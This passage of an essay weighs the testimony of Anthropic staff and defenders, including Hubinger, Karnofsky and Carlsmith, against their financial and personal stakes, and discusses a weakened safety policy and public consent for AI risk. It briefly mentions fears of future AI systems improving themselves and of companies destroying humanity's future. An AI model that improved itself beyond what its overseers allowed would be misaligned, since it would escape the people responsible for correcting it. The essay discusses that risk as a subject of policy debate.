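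Fortune notes that Anthropic had largely avoided the kind of angry resignations that OpenAI suffered. This is probably partly because its staff were happier with its approach to safety. But for people who left before mid-2024 with one of these severance agreements, silence is weak evidence that they were satisfied. Coxon's resignation letter is better evidence of whether former staff can speak now, since he criticised the company in public weeks before its record share sale.

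### Defenders with a stake in the company

Most of Anthropic's best-informed defenders work there. They know things outsiders don't, but they also have money, friendships and years of their careers invested in the company being good for the world. Their testimony deserves the most trust where it goes against those interests.

The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Hubinger, in his answer to Coxon, considered today's models low risk and thought Anthropic was trying its best. But he said that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment, and he feared what future systems might become by repeatedly improving themselves. His doubts deserve attention because he is in charge of alignment research and has good reason to say it is going well.

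Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has a larger stake in the company than most because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Her shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, though she has pledged to give away 80% of them. Karnofsky's defence of the RSP rewrite relies on his claim that some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He may be right, and he had been thinking about these questions for years before the shares were worth anything. But the claim also serves his family's interests, so it needs independent support. His admission that Anthropic let people believe in a firmer promise than it had made needs less support, because it runs against those interests.

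Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help shape Claude's character at Anthropic. Many of the company's critics would agree with much of the essay he wrote to explain the move. He put the chance that companies like Anthropic destroy humanity's future in double digits and wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He also thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He took the job anyway because he thought he could do useful work there.

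Elmore would call that a rationalisation. She could say that if the work is wrong without public consent, a thoughtful person makes it worse by lending it their good name. Carlsmith would have to answer that refusing to do the work would not give the public a choice either, since other companies would impose the risk and he would have less chance to reduce it. That is a reasonable answer for one person deciding where to work, but it is harder for Anthropic to use, because the company has the money and political influence to help give the public that choice.

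If Anthropic is justified only because nobody has stopped its rivals, as Carlsmith's position implies, then it should want a government able to stop every developer, including Anthropic. The company's usual defence has no such practical consequence. Employees who share Carlsmith's view could ask Anthropic's lobbyists to support an enforceable power to halt dangerous models, and could object when a draft bill makes that power hard to use.
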